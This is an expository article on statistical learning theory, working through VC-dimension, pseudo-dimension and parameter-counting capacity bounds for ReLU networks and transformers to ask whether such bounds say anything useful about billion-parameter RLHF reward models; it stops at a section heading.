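# Parameter-counting capacity bounds applied to billion-parameter reward models

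## Reward models, preference data and the idea of capacity

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model mistakenly gives some answers high scores, the chatbot learns to produce those too.

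Statistical learning theory studies when a rule fitted to examples will also hold for new ones. Its standard way to bound mistakes is to compare the number of examples with the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how many different patterns of output the class can produce. For neural networks, the oldest measures of capacity grow with the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and, for most modern networks, with depth. A reward model can have billions of parameters and only about a hundred thousand comparisons to learn from. Checking whether a capacity bound is still informative at that scale is mostly arithmetic, once some terms are defined.

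### How developers build and fit a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that final layer with a linear map that turns the hidden state at the last token of the answer into a single score r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this linear head as the most common design, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The new head has only a few thousand parameters, but training normally adjusts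 the rest of the network too, so a parameter count has to include the whole network.

Each record in the training data contains a prompt, the answer a person preferred and the answer they rejected, but not how much better the preferred answer was. The choice is also a judgement rather than an objective fact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may favour an answer because it is long, or because it sounds confident even though it is wrong.

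To get from choices to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It holds that people prefer answer 1 to answer 0 with probability

P(answer 1 preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r0) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r0)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each record, the training program computes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, and it adjusts the parameters to raise the sum over all n records. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the record contributes ln 0.73, or −0.31; if the scores are reversed, it contributes −1.31. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change the parameters.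 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) aptly calls this procedure logistic regression on reward differences, since it is the same old method with a very large network in place of the linear formula.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, since only differences enter the formula. The scores can therefore be shifted freely, and here they lie between 0 and an upper limit r_max. The limit is a real assumption, because without it a single surprising comparison could lower the log-likelihood by an unlimited amount. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) likewise assume that the true reward has a finite range in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. With r_max = 5, the model can assign a preference a probability of at most 99.3%, and one comparison can lower the log-likelihood by at most about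 5.

Computing a bound requires values for these quantities. The reference case is a reward model with W = 8 billion 16-bit parameters and L = 32 layers. It accepts inputs of up to T = 4,096 tokens, its training set has n = 170,000 comparisons, and r_max = 5. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built one on a 72-billion-parameter model. Eight billion is the size of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model that both *Skywork-Reward* (2024) and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) used as a base. A training set of 170,000 comparisons is also ordinary, since *Skywork-Reward* trained on 80,000 pairs and compared the result with training on sets of 378,000 and 700,000.

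The reference case has about 47,000 parameters per comparison. Other realistic choices lower that ratio, but even the smallest model in the range, trained on the largest of those datasets, would have 500 parameters per comparison.

### Why training accuracy alone proves little

The training error of a reward model is the fraction of training pairs that it puts in the wrong order. Its true error is the probability that it puts a new pair from the same source in the wrong order. Developers can compute the training error, but they care about the true error.

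A predictor can have zero training error and still do no better than chance on new data. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a predictor that stores its training examples. It returns the stored label for any input it has stored and 0 for any other input. Its training error is zero on every dataset, but its true error in the book's example is one half. The equivalent for preferences is a lookup table that scores 1 for each answer that an annotator preferred and 0 for all other text. The table orders every training pair correctly as long as no answer appears as both a winner and a loser. On a pair of new answers, both score 0, so the table cannot rank them.

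The problem is more with the class of all such tables than with this one. If someone had flipped the dataset's labels at random, another table in the class would have fitted them just as well. A perfect fit was therefore certain before anyone collected any comparisons, so it is not evidence that the model has learned what people prefer.

To avoid overfitting, practitioners commonly make only one pass over the data, and Nemotron-Cascade found that a single pass gave the best results. Practitioners also test the model on pairs kept out of training. A capacity bound instead aims to guarantee a limit on the true error without held-out pairs, using the training error and the size of the class from which the model came.

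### Shattering and VC-dimension

The argument is easiest for a finite class of N yes/no functions. Call a function bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad function gets a random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets n independent examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). The chance that any bad function in the class fits the data perfectly is then at most N·e^(−εn). Once n is well above (ln N)/ε, a function's perfect fit is evidence that its true error is at most ε. The required n grows only with the logarithm of N, so even quite large classes are manageable.

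A network with real-valued parameters can compute infinitely many functions, so counting them does not work. Instead, we count the different labellings that the network's class of functions can produce on n inputs. A class shatters a set of n inputs if it can produce all 2^n possible labellings of them. The VC-dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

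Thresholds on a line are the simplest example. Each function in the class assigns "yes" to every number below some cut-off a and "no" to the rest. The class shatters any single point, because a cut-off above the point gives it "yes" and a cut-off below gives it "no". With two points, no cut-off gives "no" to the left one and "yes" to the right one, so the VC-dimension is 1.

A straight line in a plane can classify points by labelling one side "yes" and the other "no". Three points at the corners of a triangle can receive all eight labellings, since a line can separate any corner from the other two. Four points can never receive all sixteen. If one lies within the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC-dimension of lines in a plane is therefore 3,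 and for hyperplanes in d dimensions it is d + 1.

The definition is useful because it limits how fast the number of labellings can grow once n exceeds the VC-dimension. Thresholds, for example, produce n + 1 labellings of n points, so ten points get only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC-dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labellings once n is larger than d + 1. The logarithm of this bound, d·ln(en/d), grows far more slowly than n and replaces the ln N used for a finite class.

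In both examples the VC-dimension equals the number of parameters needed to fix the function (a line in the plane with a choice of side takes three, up to scale). This is common but not always true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class built from sin(θx), with the single parameter θ, whose VC-dimension is infinite, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit any labels on suitably chosen points. Inferring capacity from a parameter count therefore requires a theorem about the particular kind of network.

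### From labels to scores

Reward models output scores, so they need a version of these ideas for real-valued functions. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which, with a suitable cut-off fixed for each input, the class can realise every pattern of outputs above and below the cut-offs. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that, for a network with a fixed architecture, the pseudo-dimension equals the VC-dimension of the yes/no functions that indicate whether the output is positive, so theorems about one carry over to the other.

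Ordering a pair of answers is a yes/no question about whether r1 − r0 is positive. The same network scores both answers, and one score is subtracted from the other. This calculation is larger than scoring a single answer, but it has the same W adjustable parameters.

A covering number measures the size of a class of functions at a chosen resolution. It is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class lies within a given distance of one of them. For example, if each function in the class gives every answer the same score, somewhere between 0 and 5, then 25 functions with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 4.9 cover the class to within 0.1. If a class instead has d independent parameters of this kind, the covering number is 25^d and its logarithm is about 3.2d. Halving the distance to 0.05 raises the logarithm only to about 3.9d. Typically, the logarithm of the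 covering number grows in proportion to the dimension of the class and only slowly with the precision. This measure of capacity also suits likelihoods, because nearly equal scores give nearly equal probabilities, and it sets the width of confidence sets for the reward.

### The guarantee, and when it is vacuous

For a class with VC-dimension d, the central result is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every function in the class satisfies

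|true error − training error| ≤ C·√((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a fixed constant. In short, the gap is at most about √(capacity / n). Because the statement covers all functions in the class at once, it covers whichever one the training procedure ends up with, and it holds whatever distribution the examples come from. Halving the gap takes four times the data.

The guarantee requires the examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as the later test cases. Once a chatbot has been trained to score highly on the reward model, its answers come from a different distribution. The guarantee also limits only the gap between training error and true error. Where annotators disagree, even the best possible reward model has some true error.

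A bound is vacuous when it is no stronger than what is known without data. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more on the gap rules nothing out. A bound of one half is hardly better, because random guessing misorders only half of all pairs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive a version with explicit constants, in which the gap is at most √(8d·ln(en/d)/n) + √(2·ln(4/δ)/n). For 170,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, this falls below 1 only if d is under about 4,500, and below one half only if d is under about 800. More careful proofs improve the constants, but the number of examples generally still has to be well above the capacity. A vacuous bound is not evidence that a model is bad, since a reward model with a true error of 5% also satisfies a bound of 300.

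### From uniform convergence to the size of networks

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, published the proofs of results that they had drafted by July 1966 and announced in a short note in 1968. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, stresses that the note was concerned with learning machines from the start, since its introduction explains that a uniform convergence theorem is needed to construct learning algorithms. The note counted labellings but did not yet make the notion of capacity explicit.

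Two decades later, Baum and Haussler (1989) took up the question for neural networks in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* They proved that a network of threshold units, which output only yes or no, has a VC-dimension below 2W·log₂(eN), where W is the number of weights and N the number of units. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they concluded that a network needs about W/ε training examples, and must fit nearly all of them, to reach a true error of ε. For 90% accuracy, that means ten examples per weight, a rule of thumb that the engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested and that they thought worked fairly well in practice. The reference case would need 80 billion comparisons, about 470,000 times as many as it has.

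Baum and Haussler's theorems do not strictly apply to a billion-parameter reward model. They could only conjecture that similar bounds hold for units with real-valued outputs, which language models use. They gave an upper bound for networks with several hidden layers but left most other questions about those networks open.

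## Theorems for ReLU networks: capacity grows as parameters times depth

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the simplest common unit with real-valued outputs. It computes max(0, z), where z is its input. The known upper and lower bounds on the capacity of ReLU networks nearly match. Bartlett and colleagues proved that every ReLU network with W parameters in L layers has a VC-dimension of at most C·W·L·log W, where C is a fixed constant. They also proved that, unless L is very small or very close to W, some ReLU network of that size has a VC-dimension of at least c·W·L·log(W/L), where c is a smaller constant.

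The two bounds differ only inside the logarithm. They grow at the same rate whenever L is well below W^0.99, as it is in any network used in practice. Doubling the depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed therefore roughly doubles the largest possible VC-dimension.

The upper bound applies to any network whose units take their inputs from earlier layers, even if some connections skip layers, and whose activation function is made of a fixed number of straight pieces. The lower bound applies only to networks that Bartlett and colleagues designed to have a high capacity, and an ordinary network of the same size may have less.

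### Why the bounds also hold for scores

The pseudo-dimension is the counterpart of VC-dimension for scores. It pairs each input x with its own cut-off t, so that each score function f defines a yes/no function of the pair (x, t), which is "yes" when f(x) exceeds t. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) explains that the pseudo-dimension of a class of score functions equals the VC-dimension of these yes/no functions.

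A slightly larger network can compute f(x) − t by taking t as an extra input wired straight to the output unit. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, show that this adds one weight and no layers. The exact equality with the VC-dimension mentioned earlier comes from the preprint by Bartlett and colleagues. Their journal version corrects it to say that the pseudo-dimension is at most the VC-dimension of a network with one more parameter and one more layer. The difference is negligible for a large network, so the order WL log W also holds for scores.

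### The upper bound: counting regions of parameter space

The proof fixes n inputs and treats the W parameters as variables. Each setting of the parameters is a point in W-dimensional space and produces one labelling of the n inputs. If the class shatters the inputs, all 2^n labellings must occur somewhere in that space. An upper bound on the number of labellings therefore also bounds n.

A network with one input and one ReLU computes f(x) = v·max(0, wx + b) + c. For the inputs x = 1 and x = 3, the lines w + b = 0 and 3w + b = 0 divide the plane of possible (w, b) into four regions. Where w + b and 3w + b are both positive, the ReLU is on for both inputs, and the outputs are v(w + b) + c and v(3w + b) + c, which are polynomials of degree 2 in the parameters. Where both sums are negative, both outputs equal c, so the two inputs always get the same label. In every region, the outputs are polynomials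 in the parameters and no longer involve the maximum.

Deeper networks need more cuts, one round per layer:

1. The input to each unit in layer 1 is linear in the parameters. The signs of these linear functions, one for each unit and each of the n inputs, divide parameter space into regions where every layer-1 unit is either on or off for each input.
2. Within such a region, the input to each unit in layer 2 is a polynomial of degree at most 2. The signs of these polynomials divide the region further, until the state of every layer-2 unit is fixed too.
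3. Each further layer multiplies by one more weight, so the input to a unit in layer i is a polynomial of degree at most i. After the last hidden layer, the network's output on each of the n inputs is a single polynomial of degree at most L within each region. Its sign is the label.

What remains is to count how many pieces each round can create. This is the job of Warren's lemma, which Hugh Warren published in 1968 and which Bartlett and colleagues use in a slightly improved form. If M polynomials have degree at most D in V variables, and V is at most M, then the number of different patterns of signs they can take is at most

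2·(2eMD/V)^V.

Twenty lines in a plane show why this is useful. Twenty signs could in principle form 2^20 patterns, over a million, but twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 regions. The lemma, with M = 20, D = 1 and V = 2, gives a bound of about 5,900. This bound is loose but has the right form, with the number of polynomials in the base and the number of variables in the exponent. For a fixed number of variables, it therefore grows only polynomially with the number of polynomials.

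Let k_i be the number of units in layer i, and W_i the number of parameters in layers 1 to i together. In layer i there are n·k_i polynomials, one for each unit and input, in W_i variables. Multiplying the lemma's bounds for all the layers gives

number of labellings ≤ the product, over i = 1 to L, of 2·(2e·n·i·k_i / W_i)^(W_i).

The lemma needs at least as many polynomials as variables, which holds once n is at least W. The exponents add up to W_1 + … + W_L, which is at most WL. The number of labellings therefore grows no faster than a power of n with exponent WL, while shattering n points requires 2^n labellings. Since 2^n overtakes that power once n exceeds WL by a logarithmic factor, the largest n that can be shattered is of order WL log W. The factor W comes from the number of variables, and L comes from repeating the count in every layer.

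The argument also works for comparisons, where the label is the sign of r1 − r0, because within each final region the difference of the two polynomials is still a polynomial of degree at most L. The proof must fix the on/off states for 2n answers instead of n, which puts an extra factor of 2 inside the brackets. The exponents do not change, so the capacity bound for comparing pairs is of the same order as the bound for scoring single answers.

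### Explicit constants and effective depth

Solving the inequality gives the main upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which is Theorem 7 in the journal version and Theorem 6 in the preprint. For a ReLU network with more than two units,

VC-dimension ≤ L + L̄·W·log₂(4eR·log₂(2eR)),

where L̄ = (W_1 + … + W_L)/W and R = 1·k_1 + 2·k_2 + … + L·k_L.

R enters only through logarithms, so the important new quantity is L̄, the effective depth. A parameter in the first layer belongs to each of W_1, …, W_L, so it counts L times in the sum, while a parameter in the last layer counts once. The effective depth is thus the average number of layers from a parameter to the output, including the parameter's own layer. It is close to 1 if nearly all the parameters are in the last layer, close to L if nearly all are in the first, and (L + 1)/2 if every layer has the same number.

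Parameters near the input count for more because changing an early weight shifts the on/off boundaries of units in all the later layers. An early weight is therefore a variable in every round of cutting, while a weight in the output layer is a variable only in the last. The upper bound alone doesn't prove that early weights add more capacity, since the extra count might be slack in the proof. But the networks that Bartlett and colleagues built for their lower bound also have most of their parameters near the input, which is decent evidence that the effect is real.

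Consider a small network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, and one output. Counting one bias per unit, it has 220 parameters in the first layer, 420 in the second and 21 in the third, so W = 661. The first-layer parameters count three times, the second-layer ones twice and the output ones once, which adds up to 1,521. The effective depth is 1,521/661, or about 2.3, and R = 20 + 40 + 3 = 63. The theorem then gives

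VC-dimension ≤ 3 + 1,521 × 12.49 ≈ 19,000,

or about 29 for each parameter. Most of that comes from the logarithm. The neat formula costs little here, since solving the product inequality numerically lowers the limit only to about 16,600.

Tracking which layer the parameters are in tightens the bound more. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian, 2017), an early version of the same work, gave a shorter proof that counts all W parameters at every layer and rounds up generously elsewhere. The resulting bound has the same order, WL log W, but the proof's last explicit inequality gives an upper bound of about 330,000 on this network's VC-dimension. The two proofs' bounds differ by a factor of 17 on this network, so anyone computing a bound needs to say which proof they used.

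### The lower bound: storing labels in the digits of a weight

A network can have a capacity well above its number of parameters because a real-valued parameter can store many labels, one in each binary digit, and a deep enough network can read the digits out one after another. This technique is called bit extraction, and *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) traces it to a lower bound from 1998.

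Suppose there are two weights, A and B, with three binary digits each. They can store labels for six inputs, where each input names a weight and a digit position. If the desired labels are yes, no, yes for A and no, yes, yes for B, then set

A = 0.101 in binary = 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625,
B = 0.011 in binary = 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375.

An input consists of five numbers. Two of them mark the weight (1, 0 for A and 0, 1 for B) and three mark the position (0, 0, 1 for the third digit). To look up the third label of A, the network works as follows:

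1. The first layer multiplies A and B by their markers and adds the results. This gives a = 0.625.
2. Two ReLUs compute max(0, 8a − 3) − max(0, 8a − 4). The result is 1 if a is at least 1/2 and 0 if a is at most 3/8, and a multiple of 1/8 never lies in between. Here it is 1, the first digit.
3. The network computes 2a minus that digit, which moves the remaining digits up one place. The result is 0.25, or 0.01 in binary.
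4. The same calculation gives 0 for the second digit, leaving 0.5, and then 1 for the third.
5. For each position, a ReLU computes max(0, marker + digit − 1), which is 1 only if the marker and the digit are both 1. The sum over the three positions is 1, so the label is yes.

A and B can each take eight values, which gives 64 settings, one for each possible labelling of six inputs. The class therefore shatters all six inputs by varying only two weights. The rest of the network is fixed and extracts the digits of A and B.

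At this size the trick is inefficient, because the machinery for reading the digits needs far more than six parameters. It becomes efficient in larger networks, where all the stored weights share the same machinery. If q weights store m digits each, the class shatters a set of q·m inputs. Reading one digit takes a fixed number of layers, so m can be proportional to L, and q can be proportional to W. *Almost Linear VC-Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, 1998) uses this construction to obtain a lower bound of order WL.

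The extra logarithm in the newer result comes from reading r digits at a time. Bartlett and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and use 2^r small detectors side by side to find the part that contains the stored number. This gives r digits in five layers. The number of detectors doubles with each additional digit, so r can be at most about log(W/L), which is enough to turn WL into WL log(W/L).

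For example, by their exact counts, a network with 100,000 stored weights of 100 digits each that reads five digits at a time has 103 layers and about 111,000 parameters in total. Its VC-dimension is at least 10 million, or about 90 per parameter. Reading one digit at a time would use about 7,700 fewer parameters but require 503 layers.

Bit extraction cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor. As a number with m binary digits runs through its possible values in order, its last digit alternates between 0 and 1, so a network that computes this digit must switch its output 2^m − 1 times. When a piecewise-linear network takes a single real input, its output consists of straight segments, each of which can cross the halfway level only once. Bartlett and colleagues show that there are at most about (CW/L)^L segments, where C is a constant, so the network can read at most on the order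 of L log(W/L) digits.

The construction also needs very precise parameters. A weight stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 labels, but the construction stores more labels per weight as the network gets deeper. The detectors also have to become sharper, because with m binary digits the gap between neighbouring values is only 2^−m. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* encodes the labels in base 3, using only the digits 0 and 1. Numbers that begin with 0 are then below 1/6 and numbers that begin with 1 are at least 1/3, however many digits follow. This keeps the gap at each step wide, but the stored weight still needs as much precision as before.

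### Older bounds and other activation functions

The region-counting proof grew out of Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), which bounded the VC-dimension of any class whose labels follow from a logical formula made of polynomial inequalities. If the formula has s distinct inequalities of degree at most D in V parameters, the VC-dimension is at most 2V·log₂(8eDs). A ReLU network fits this description, with a separate case for every combination of units that are on or off. The number of cases is exponential in the number of units U, so its logarithm is proportional to U and the bound is of order WU. Goldberg and Jerrum's own version was of order W². For the 661-parameter network, which has 41 units, the 2V·log₂(8eDs) bound is about 100,000, five times the layer-by-layer bound.

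Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir introduced the layer-by-layer count and obtained a bound of WL log W + WL². For a fixed number of layers, this is of order W log W, which is why their title includes "almost linear". For networks of unlimited depth, they gave W². Bartlett and colleagues removed the WL² term for piecewise-linear networks.

The following table compares activation functions, leaving out constant factors. The upper bounds hold for every network with the given activation, and the lower bounds hold for at least one such network.

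| Activation | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (yes/no) | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU and other piecewise-linear | WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise-polynomial | WL log W + WL² | WL log(W/L) |
| Sigmoid and tanh | W⁴ | WL log(W/L) |

Depth makes no difference for threshold networks because a threshold unit outputs a constant within each region. The later polynomials therefore don't depend on the weights of earlier layers, so every parameter counts once and the effective depth is 1. Bit extraction fails for the same reason, since the first threshold layer outputs only zeros and ones and cannot pass on a stored number with its digits intact.

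Adding linear units to a threshold network can raise its capacity. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) studied networks with p threshold units and s linear units per layer, where the linear units pass on real numbers. Their VC-dimension is of order L²ps or Lp², whichever is larger, up to a logarithm. These networks have about Lp² parameters. With only a few linear units, the capacity is close to that of a pure threshold network, but with s = p it reaches L²p², or about WL, the same as for ReLUs. The W log W bound therefore can't be relied on for a network that also has linear connections around its thresholds.

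For piecewise-polynomial activations, such as the square of a ReLU, the degree of the polynomials grows exponentially with depth rather than by one per layer. The logarithm of the degree, which appears in Warren's lemma, therefore grows in proportion to depth and adds the extra factor of L to the upper bound. Nobody has found a network whose capacity is large enough to require that factor. Bartlett and colleagues think that closing the gap will take a new technique, and *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) still relies on the old bounds of W² and L²W log W for powers of ReLUs.

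Sigmoids are much harder because they contain an exponential. No division of parameter space turns the output into a polynomial, so Warren's lemma does not apply. Karpinski and Macintyre (1997) instead used the theory of Pfaffian functions, a broad family that includes exponentials and has its own limits on the number of regions. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli, 2024) uses the same approach for networks that operate on graphs. The large numbers in its proof come from a factor of about 2^(q²/2) in the limit on the number of regions, where q is the number of parameters W times the number of units U. The logarithm of this factor is of order W²U², which is at most W⁴ because a network has no more units than parameters. For a sigmoid network of the same shape as the small example, W²U² is already 734 million, compared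 with 19,000 for the ReLU version.

I doubt anyone believes that sigmoid networks really have that much capacity.

D'Inverno and colleagues attribute the gap to the current limits of the mathematics. The lower bound in the table holds because bit extraction needs only a threshold and a straight line, and a sigmoid behaves like the first when its weights are very large and like the second when they are very small. For networks with a single hidden layer of d units, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives an upper bound of order d²W² and a lower bound of only W log W. Progress has been slow. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), the best earlier lower limit on the size of sigmoid networks with unrestricted weights still rested on the 1997 bound. The gap matters for language models because their attention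 layers, like sigmoids, contain exponentials.

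## Theorems for transformers: hard attention, softmax and context length

The ReLU theorems apply to feed-forward networks, which take an input of fixed length. Language models are transformers, which take a sequence of T tokens and compute a hidden state for each one. A transformer consists of L blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each hidden state separately, with the same weights at every position.

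An attention layer contains several heads. Each head applies three linear maps to every hidden state, which give a query, a key and a value. The score s_ij of position j for position i is the inner product of the query at i and the key at j. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of j = e^(s_ij) / (sum of e^(s_ik) over all positions k that i can use).

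The head's output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by these weights. In most language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) show in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that capacity depends on the context length T, but only logarithmically, even though the number of parameters does not depend on T. They study hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position or splits it equally among tied positions. Softmax approaches hard attention as the scores are scaled up. For example, softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but multiplying the scores by ten raises the first weight to about 0.99995.

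For hard-attention transformers with ReLU feed-forward networks, Yang and colleagues prove that the VC-dimension is at most C·W·L·log(TW), where C is a constant. They also prove that some architecture has a VC-dimension of at least c·W·L·log(TW/L), if W is at least a constant times L. Their classifier applies a linear map to the last hidden state and outputs "yes" if the result is positive, so it is a reward model with a cut-off at zero. The upper bound is the ReLU bound with an extra factor of T inside the logarithm, which raises the base-2 logarithm from about 33 to about 45 in the reference case.

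### The upper bound: comparing every pair of scores

The proof extends the region-counting argument for ReLU networks, but hard attention requires a new kind of cut in parameter space. If q_i is the query at position i, and k_p and k_r are the keys at positions p and r, then the sign of

q_i · (k_p − k_r)

shows which of the two positions has the higher score. Zero means a tie. Once the signs for all pairs are fixed, so is the winner, and the head simply outputs the winner's value (or the plain average of the tied values). The scores determine the region but do not appear in the output. This keeps the polynomials simple, because each block raises the degree of the hidden states by only a fixed amount.

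An input of T tokens gives each head (T³ − T)/6 pairs to compare, or about 11 billion for 4,096 tokens. With four tokens, for example, the positions can attend to 1, 2, 3 and 4 positions respectively, which gives 0 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 pairs per head.

Fortunately, only the logarithm of this number matters. A block has at most about W heads, so for n inputs its attention layer adds on the order of nWT³ polynomials in W variables. By Warren's lemma, the logarithm of the number of pieces into which block i cuts a region is then at most of order W·log(nT³i). The ReLUs add another nWT or so polynomials, which contribute a similar but smaller term. Summing over the L blocks shows that if the class shatters n inputs, then

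n ≤ C·W·L·(log n + log T + log L).

Solving for n gives a bound of order WL log(TW), since L is at most W. The cube in T³ only multiplies log T by 3, so finding the winner with fewer comparisons would not change the order.

The argument still holds if the token embeddings are trainable, because the first hidden states are then linear in the parameters. It also holds for comparisons between answers, as it does for ReLU networks.

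### The lower bound: a table in the context

A ReLU network can store labels in the digits of a weight, but it needs many extra units to read several digits at once. Attention needs far fewer because the input can include the decoding table. Yang and colleagues fill the context with every combination of B labels, one per position, and use each trainable weight to store a list of positions to look up. Since T − 1 positions can hold all 2^B combinations when B is about log₂ T, each lookup retrieves about log₂ T labels.

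Suppose there are T = 5 tokens and L = 3 blocks. The first four tokens represent the four ways to label a pair of inputs, and the fifth contains the query.

| Position | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |

Suppose one weight must store three pairs of labels: yes/no, yes/yes and no/yes. These are at positions 1, 3 and 2 in the table. The construction writes the positions as digits in base 2T, which is 10 here, so the weight is 0.132.

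Each input asks for one label, for example the first label of the second pair. Its context tokens then contain only the "first label" column, along with the numbers t and −t² for each position t. The network finds the answer as follows:

1. Markers in the last token show which weight to use and which pair to read. The first block uses them to compute r = 1.32, ten times the stored weight.
2. The head gives position t the score 2rt − t², which is highest for the whole number nearest to r. The scores for positions 0 to 3 are 0, 1.64, 1.28 and −1.08, so position 1 wins.
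3. The feed-forward network computes 10 × (1.32 − 1) = 3.2, which moves the next position to the front.
4. In the second block, position 3 wins, and the head copies the label there, which is "yes". A small group of ReLUs adds this label to the output because the block's number matches the marker. The third block looks up position 2, but its number doesn't match, so its label has no effect.

This one weight stores six labels. Each further block adds another lookup for every stored weight and needs only a constant number of parameters, so nearly all of a large network's parameters can be stored weights. With L lookups per stored weight and log₂ T labels per lookup, the class shatters on the order of WL log T inputs.

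The rest of the lower bound, WL log(W/L), follows from the earlier result for ReLU networks. If every head in the last position attends only to that position, attention has no effect and the transformer is an ordinary ReLU network.

Edelman and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that the capacity must grow at least as fast as log T, even with a fixed number of parameters. Their result was compatible with a bound that only adds log T to the other terms, but the table construction shows that log T multiplies WL.

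As with bit extraction, the construction needs implausibly precise weights. With 4,096 tokens and 32 blocks, each weight would store 352 labels and need more than 400 binary digits, while the weights in the reference case have 16. The inputs are also artificial, since they are lists of specially chosen numbers instead of text. This second limitation is less serious because Yang and colleagues obtain the same rate of growth with ordinary tokens if the transformer first writes out the table as a chain of thought and then looks up the answer. T must then include the tokens the transformer writes.

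### Why softmax breaks the upper bound

With softmax, the scores remain in the output as exponents, so Warren's lemma does not apply, just as it does not apply to sigmoid networks.

For two positions with scores a and b, softmax gives the first a weight of e^a/(e^a + e^b), which equals sigmoid(a − b). As Yang and colleagues point out, a softmax layer can therefore simulate sigmoid units, and it has the same difficulties.

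The lower bound of order WL log(TW/L) on VC-dimension also holds for some softmax transformers. Its proof uses only finitely many inputs, and in each lookup one position scores strictly higher than all the others. Multiplying the queries by a large enough constant therefore brings softmax as close to hard attention as the proof needs. Nobody has proved an upper bound for softmax close to this lower bound.

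### Counting operations and exponentials

The standard upper bound for networks with exponentials counts the steps needed to compute the output. It is Theorem 8.14 in Anthony and Bartlett's textbook *Neural Network Learning* (1999), and Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*, state it in two forms. Suppose that an algorithm computes a yes/no output from W parameters and an input in at most K steps. Each step can be an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, a comparison that decides what to do next, an exponential, or the output itself. Then

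VC-dimension ≤ K²·W·(W + 19·log₂(9W)).

If at most E of the steps are exponentials, then also

VC-dimension ≤ (W(E + 1))² + 11·W(E + 1)·(K + log₂(9W(E + 1))).

The second form is much better for large transformers, where nearly all the steps are additions and multiplications. It is still loose, even without softmax, because the theorem doesn't use the network's layered structure. For a ReLU network, which has no exponentials and needs about 2W steps, the second form gives roughly 23W², compared with WL log W from the layer-by-layer proof.

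With softmax, each head computes one exponential for every pair of positions. If there are H heads per block, E is of order LHT², and the leading term of the bound is of order

W²·L²·H²·T⁴.

Doubling the context length multiplies this by 16, whereas for hard attention it adds only 1 to log₂(TW). Comparing two answers also raises the bound more than before. The algorithm has to score both, which doubles the number of exponentials and makes the bound about four times as large.

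Jiao and colleagues treat T as a constant and stress that the bound is quadratic in the number of parameters. They say this is why the learning rates they prove for transformers are slower than the best possible. It remains open whether capacity actually grows quadratically, although Karpinski and Macintyre conjectured that upper bounds of this type could be improved.

He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, found a similar gap when they varied only the depth. For softmax transformers of fixed width, both W and K grow in proportion to the number of blocks, L, so the first form of the theorem gives an upper bound of order L⁴. The lower bound is of order L², because these transformers contain ordinary ReLU networks.

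### A bound of order T⁴ that includes layer normalisation

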